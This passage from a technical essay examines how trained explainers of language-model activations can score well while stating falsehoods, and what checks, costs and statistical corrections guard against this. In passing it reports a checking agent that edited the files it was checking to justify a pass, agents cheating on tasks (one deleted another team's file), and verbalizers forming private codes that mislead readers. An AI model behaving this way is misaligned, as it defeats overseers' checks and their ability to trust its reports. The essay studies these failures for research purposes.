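The verbalizer that started from false statements nearly caught up in reconstruction, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The control improved its reconstruction while losing almost two thirds of its plausible claims. Reinforcement learning therefore removed text that didn't help the reconstructor, but it didn't remove text merely because it was false.

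These results come from one small and fairly old model, using a fifth of the documents in Anthropic's own setup for it. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more reliable, though its FVE was lower, at 0.61. About 64% of its claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The models and judges differed, but the comparison gives no reason to think that a higher FVE means more truthful text.

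"Plausible" also refers to the input text, not the activation. An activation needn't contain every detail of the text, so a verbalizer that guesses a detail wrongly may still be describing an accurate general impression. Even so, it shouldn't state the guess as fact.

### How false text can rebuild an activation

A few true fragments may be enough for reconstruction. Even when Claude was told to write only false statements, it nearly always quoted the snippet's final word correctly. Earlier work found that the passage about the final token matters most for reconstruction, and a verbalizer trained only on that passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

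The false statements may also have followed a pattern. If Claude tends to write about Portuguese villages when the text concerns Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn to translate one into the other. Claude's explanation then works as a code between the two models, and a person who reads it as English will be misled. Both accounts could be true, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

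In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed one specific claim at a time in explanations from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims. The test misses many real effects, so the true share is probably higher, but the reconstruction score seems to depend mostly on the explanation's general subject. In a separate experiment on artificial texts with known contents, all five ordinary training runs developed private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

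The geometry helps to explain why a false detail costs so little. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied a released NLA whose reconstructions miss the true activation by about 22 degrees. Changing one token in a description moves the reconstruction by about 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to the existing error. If the angle were exactly right, the new error $\theta$ would satisfy

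$$\cos\theta = \cos 22^\circ\,\cos 1.6^\circ,$$

which gives $\theta\approx 22.06^\circ$. So the change adds only 0.06 degrees, which is also the average that Denamganaï measured for descriptions with one claim changed, such as "trademark" to "copyright". Light rewording that kept every claim intact added 1.78 degrees. The reward can therefore favor a false description over a true one in different words.

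Denamganaï also tested whether the reconstructor could identify the right description. It scored the original above a description of some other activation in all 320 comparisons, but above a version with one claim changed in only 60% of comparisons, where chance is 50%. The second figure is hard to interpret because Denamganaï assumed that the original descriptions were true. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from Anthropic's NLA for the same model to be unsupported or contradicted, so many comparisons may have pitted one false claim against another. The test still shows that the score is barely sensitive to a change in one claim.

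Šekrst and Geld describe the problem as the difference between identifying a state and explaining it. Suppose an explainer writes that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the activation, so the second could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording leads to a similar vector.

### Why the score lost its value as evidence

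The FVE became much worse at distinguishing the two verbalizers in the Carthage study once both had trained on it. They scored 0.61 and 0.33 before reinforcement learning but were only 0.02 apart afterwards, although plausible claims were still about eleven times as common in the control.

A score is evidence that an explanation is true to the extent that true explanations reach it more often than false ones. Training reinforces any text that scores high. If false text can score high, training will make such text more common, and the same score will be weaker evidence of truth. A high FVE remains good evidence that the text identifies the activation, because that is what training rewards.

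The problem remains even with a better score if the explainer is trained on that score. Dingeto rewarded a verbalizer for making claims that the reconstruction depends on. The reward rose under two training methods, but a separate audit of individual claims found no improvement. The verbalizer had merged and rearranged its sentences, which changed what the score counted.

The explainer therefore has to be tested with a different check that was not used in training. Šekrst and Geld define an independent check as one that the verbalizer's training could not have adapted to. New text alone is not enough, because a private code can work on new text too.

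### Which check would have caught it?

Comparing each claim with the source text caught the failure, and it is the simplest check available. It would have worked without the control, since a rate of 0.7% is alarming by itself. But it can only settle claims about the text, not whether the model is planning a rhyme or suspects that it is being tested.

Several other checks would probably have missed it. Performance recovery measures much the same thing as the FVE, so the two verbalizers should score similarly on it. Description length wouldn't help much either, because both verbalizers write under the same token limit.

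The false text might also have passed a prediction test. Lek and colleagues gave a language model only the descriptions from Anthropic's released NLAs and asked it to pick the true continuation of the source text from ten options. It was right 97% to 99% of the time, although most claims in those descriptions were unsupported. A correct theme and final word may be enough for this task. Karvonen and colleagues ran the harder test, on the effects of editing a prompt, and an NLA with an ordinary warm start was one of the tools that gave no benefit. That test would have flagged the false verbalizer but might not have distinguished it from the control.

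Replacing the reconstructor would detect only part of the problem. In Dingeto's artificial texts, private codes lost most of their effect when a separately trained reconstructor read them, while true claims kept theirs. The same swap should expose a code about Portuguese villages. But any competent reconstructor can use a correctly quoted final word, so the false verbalizer would probably keep some of its high score.

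Causal intervention is the most promising way to test claims that can't be checked against the source text. Šekrst and Geld propose editing one claim at a time, as in the rhyming experiment. If the edit doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, one can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behavior changes as the claim implies. The test still uses the reconstructor from training, but the model under study was not trained to make the test succeed. Judging from Dingeto's 2%, most of the specific claims would fail at the first step.

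Such tests can still leave open what a state means. Anthropic reports that NLA descriptions suggested Opus 4.6 suspected a test on 26% of problems from a coding benchmark. It also reports that, in other evaluations, steering the model toward or away from such suspicion changed the measure as expected. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and ordinary use, but they point out that it might represent artificial-looking prompts rather than a belief about being tested.

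### Keeping the second check out of training

Improving the reward can still help if the check stays separate. The original reward can miss useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. The description "horizontal" rules out half the possibilities, but left and right average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess is no better than before. Lek and colleagues changed the task by giving the reconstructor a noisy version of the activation and having it use the description to remove the noise. In that task, "horizontal" does help.

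This change lowered the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 78% to 61% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 84% to 72% on Qwen2.5-7B, with little overall loss of usefulness. The judge that measured these shares was not used in the training, so the improvement is probably real, but the error rate is still very high.

Dingeto instead trained the model under study to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. A separate classifier that takes only the activation as input could then check the verbalizer's claims about those facts. In a small language model, the classifier ranked a true claim above a false one 96% of the time, compared with 82% without the extra training. The figure was still 95% when an adversary replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high. But the method covers only facts chosen in advance, and it requires changing the model being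 explained.

The fact-check can also be part of the reward. A July 2026 forum post, *fixing rewards for nla to reduce confabulation*, tried this with Qwen 3.6-27B and reported more truthful descriptions. The reward counts only exact matches with the source text. In one text that Lek and colleagues used, Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. A description that said Grizzell was Hart's manager would contain both names and could earn the reward. Catching that mistake would take another check.

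## Can checking keep pace with automated explanation?

Explanations have become cheap to produce. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used an agent, a language model that runs its own experiments, to explain 84 small circuits. This cost between $34 and $148 in total with the three commercial models they tried. To keep pace, checks must be similarly cheap, and they must stay reliable when someone tests thousands of explanations and keeps the best.

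### What one test costs

A forward pass, which runs a network once on a text, takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each token. An optimization step also computes gradients, so it takes about three times as many operations. Both counts grow in proportion to the size of the network.

| Check | Work for one test | What else raises the cost | What is hard to automate |
|---|---|---|---|
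| Performance recovery | A forward pass of the original and one of the copy | More text | Choosing the text and the baseline |
| Adversarial removal | Often hundreds of optimization steps | A stronger adversary | Deciding when the adversary has tried hard enough |
| Interchange intervention | Up to three forward passes per swap, plus training if the map is learned | Rarer errors, more claims | Deciding where to intervene |
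| Prediction | Two predictor calls per question, with and without the explanation | A larger predictor, a smaller gain to detect, more explanations | Inventing questions that separate rival mechanisms |
| Description length | A count of bits, plus a performance test to measure the error | A larger dictionary | Choosing the code and finding shorter explanations |

Performance recovery takes the least compute because one test covers a whole dictionary, regardless of the number of labels. For a network with 8 billion weights, a test on a million tokens takes about 80 seconds on a processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second.

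Interventions test claims one at a time, but they are affordable. With prompts of 20 tokens, even the 300,000 random swaps needed to catch an error that affects one case in 100,000 would take 12 minutes on the same processor. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of how well AI systems choose experiments, prices such a processor at $2.50 an hour. At that rate, testing one claim would cost 50 cents, and testing 10,000 would cost $5,000.

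Prediction tests cost more. In the study by Mayne and colleagues, explanations improved the strongest predictors' accuracy by about five percentage points. Reliably detecting a gain of that size, such as from 70% to 75%, can take 1,250 questions, or 2,500 predictor calls. At one cent per call, testing each explanation would cost $25.

### Every circuit or a sample

Méloux and colleagues could count the rival explanations of their XOR network because it had only 18 connections, which allow 262,144 possible circuits. Each extra connection doubles that number. A computer that tests a million circuits a second would need about a quarter of a second for 18 connections and about 36,000 years for 60.

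Researchers therefore have to test a sample of cases in large networks. Sampling works well for finding common errors in networks of any size, but it can't rule out rival explanations. It can also miss errors that appear only in cases it almost never samples, such as combinations of removed components that only an adversary finds.

### The best of a thousand guesses

Suppose we test 1,000 worthless explanations on the same 100 yes-or-no predictions, and each one amounts to independent guessing. On average they will get 50 right each, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best will get about 66. A single such explanation has only about one chance in 1,100 of doing that well, so it will look impressive to anyone who doesn't know about the other 999. With a million such explanations, the best will get about 74.

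The simplest remedy is to test the winning explanation on 100 new questions, where a worthless one should score only about 50. This stops working if researchers respond to a failure by trying the runner-up on the same questions, then the next one, because they are then using the new questions to select an explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn guard against this by showing the AI system its scores on one set of data and grading its final submission on another, whose scores it never sees.

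Another remedy is to raise the standard for passing with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance of a false success by the number of explanations. To keep the chance that any of the 1,000 worthless explanations passes below 5%, we would require at least 70 correct answers out of 100. But a useful explanation that is right 65% of the time would then pass only 17% of the time. With 400 questions, the threshold falls to 60%, or 240 correct answers, and the same explanation would pass about 98% of the time.

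The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It limits the expected share of worthless explanations among those accepted. Each of $m$ explanations gets a p-value, the probability that a worthless explanation would do at least as well. We sort these from smallest to largest and accept the first $k$, where $k$ is the largest number for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and $q$ is the share we are willing to tolerate. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 explanations are right 65% of the time and the rest are guesses. With 100 questions and $q=5\%$, we would accept explanations with about 65 or more correct answers. This would keep around 54 of the good ones and one or two worthless ones, whereas the Bonferroni correction would keep only 17 of the good ones.

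*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) uses this correction when its agent searches for features that respond to a topic or language. But another experiment in the paper has a selection problem. The agent starts with a standard description of a feature and revises it up to four times. It tests each version on 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 that shouldn't, then ranks the versions on seven measures. A revision ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet.

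If all five versions were equally good, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. These figures therefore give little evidence that revision helps, although the chance level is lower where the agent stopped early. Some revisions look much better than the original. One replaced a description about "knowledge and understanding" in technology with one about informal French phrasing, which the original had missed. A fairer test would compare only the final revision with the original, on new prompts.

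Researchers can also register a claim in advance by recording the prediction, the test and the result that would count as failure. This prevents them from choosing a favorable measure afterwards, and an automatic log makes the registration easy to verify. Jaffe and Sherburn found that a version of Claude Opus 5.0 made to think for longer between experiments often wrote down numerical predictions. It used compute about 1.4 times as efficiently as the ordinary version, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may have been no improvement. It also read more widely, which may account for some of any gain.

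None of these remedies works if worthless explanations pass for a reason other than luck. For example, if the explanations reveal the answers, all 1,000 could pass on new questions.

### What research agents have achieved

Khan and colleagues used circuits from small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Their agent examines a component, proposes what it does and tests the proposal with an intervention, making up to three attempts. With the best model for each measure, the agent put 79% of components in the correct category out of five and identified the overall task in 83% of circuits. Always choosing the most common category would have been correct for 44% of components. The agent's written descriptions were less accurate, scoring at most 0.59 out of 1.

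Most failures came during testing. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52% of its attempts to run code succeeded, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose tests were weaker. The researchers also let Claude Code, a general programming agent, work on 31 of the circuits without their fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks correctly as their agent did, but it ran a causal test in only 15 cases and never loaded the network in four. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that an agent has tested its explanation.

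*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compared an agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits. The agent made an average of 14.2 tool calls per component, but did not consistently beat a model that received a fixed set of results and explained them in one attempt. The underlying model, Claude Opus 4.1, could recite one of the published circuits from memory. But its explanations became much worse when the researchers replaced most of the experimental results with noise, so it wasn't relying on memory alone.

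The published explanations were not always a reliable standard either. One paper describes a part of the network as attending to the previous token, but Haklay and colleagues found that it attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 texts.

Agents can check other agents' work more directly by rerunning it. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) had an agent do this for 20 interpretability projects by agents and 10 by people. In one project, a research agent had concluded that the evidence "strongly supports" its circuit, although the circuit's score was −4.2% of the full model's. The checking agent found 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, plus 51 they missed. It usually took under 30 minutes on the agents' projects and about an hour on the human ones, while people averaged 2.2 hours per project. The researchers counted a problem if any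 of three runs reported it, which catches more real problems but also produces more false alarms. In early runs, the checking agent sometimes edited the files it was checking to justify a pass, so the researchers restricted its access.

Newer models are better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn designed eight AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one, and on the other seven it used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human expert on each task. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for people. These tasks have a fast and accurate score, which most mechanistic claims lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of two other models fell by about half, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

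Models were also worse than experts at deciding whether a result was significant. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between runs, but Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new random seed. This is a serious weakness in interpretability research, where features and circuits often change with the seed.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on everyday work at the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard expected of employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

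Models are not yet good at judging which research is worth doing, either. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to choose between two AI safety proposals at a time. It agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

### Cheap tests or copies of one error

A severe test is one that a false claim would probably fail. Automation should make severe tests much more common, because people often skip them when they are tedious. An agent can run 300,000 swaps, repeat an analysis with 20 seeds and compare every score with those of random networks. It can also ask another agent to try to refute an explanation. On this view, the number of explanations is no problem, since each can be tested more severely than most explanations written by people are now.

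The opposing argument is that automation multiplies claims that share an undetected error. If a dictionary merges two features that the network uses separately, 10,000 accurate labels for its entries won't correct the mistake. Similarly, the false-statement verbalizer in the previous section repeated one kind of error across almost all its claims.

Checkers can share errors too. The agent built by Bai and colleagues missed 23% of the problems that people found. If two checkers with that miss rate made independent errors, both would miss only about 5% of the problems, but two copies of the same model could make the same errors and still miss 23%.

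Cheating makes selection more dangerous. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent freed storage space by deleting a file that another team was still using.

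Agents may cheat more often or less often in interpretability, but even a low rate could matter. Suppose that agents produce 1,000 explanations, that cheating always earns a top score and that we keep the best 100. At Gemini 4 Neon's rate of 8.0%, 80 of the 100 would come from cheating, and at 0.8%, eight would. Testing those 100 explanations on new questions helps only if the agents can't cheat on those questions as well.

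Which argument is right depends mainly on whether the checks fail independently of the explanations and of one another. Using models from different companies may help, although they often learn from similar text. A better approach is to mix known false explanations in with the real ones and measure how many the checks miss. If the checks catch all of 300 planted explanations, we can be about 95% confident that the miss rate for errors of that kind is below 1%. But this doesn't cover kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. Chenhao Tan, who worked on the checking agent with Bai, argues in the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* that interpretability can't advance through automation without automated evaluation, and that we still lack the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

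### When every part passes but the whole fails

Checking one component usually leaves the rest of the network running normally, which can hide how components work together. Khan and colleagues found an example in how Llama 3 8B adds three numbers. Three attention heads, separate parts of an attention block, can carry the third number to the position where the model answers. The researchers removed heads and measured accuracy on 99 sums that the full model gets right.

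| Heads removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Main head | 74.7% |
| First backup | 98.0% |
| Second backup | about 100% |
| Main head and first backup | 41.4% |
| All three | 12.1% |

Removing each of the three heads alone lowers accuracy by amounts that add up to about 27 points, but removing them together lowers it by 88. Someone who tested each head separately could conclude that two of them hardly matter. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 first claimed that the second backup was a main route, but its test refuted this. The agent then proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by removing all three.

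Small errors also add up. If an explanation makes 200 claims and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 13%. Errors can make one another worse, too. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced four MLPs at once, the loss rose far more than when they replaced any one of them alone.

Testing combinations becomes expensive as the number of components or claims grows. Haklay and colleagues check whether two attention heads do the same job by swapping their weights in two separate parts, running the model on 40 prompts for each part. Checking every pair takes 12,240 runs for a circuit of 18 heads and 161,280 for one of 64. A set of 10,000 claims has about 50 million pairs. At 50 cents per test, testing them all would cost $25 million, compared with $5,000 for testing each claim separately.

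Researchers can instead test all the claims at once by measuring performance recovery. This takes about as much work as testing one claim, but a failure doesn't show which claim is wrong. If only one of 200 is wrong, they can find it in about eight rounds by testing half of the remaining claims each time. This search can fail if the network has backup routes, because both halves may pass when the original parts left in the untested half compensate for an error in the tested half. Passing the combined test doesn't prove that every claim is right, because errors can cancel out.

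A good explanation could reduce the number of pairs to test by identifying which parts interact. If each of 10,000 parts interacts with 10 others, testing all 50,000 interactions would cost $25,000. But the explanation also implies that the other pairs don't interact. Testing 300 of those pairs at random would probably reveal an interaction if more than 1% of them interacted. But 1% of these roughly 50 million pairs is 500,000, so even if the sample found nothing, the explanation could be missing ten times as many interactions as it lists.
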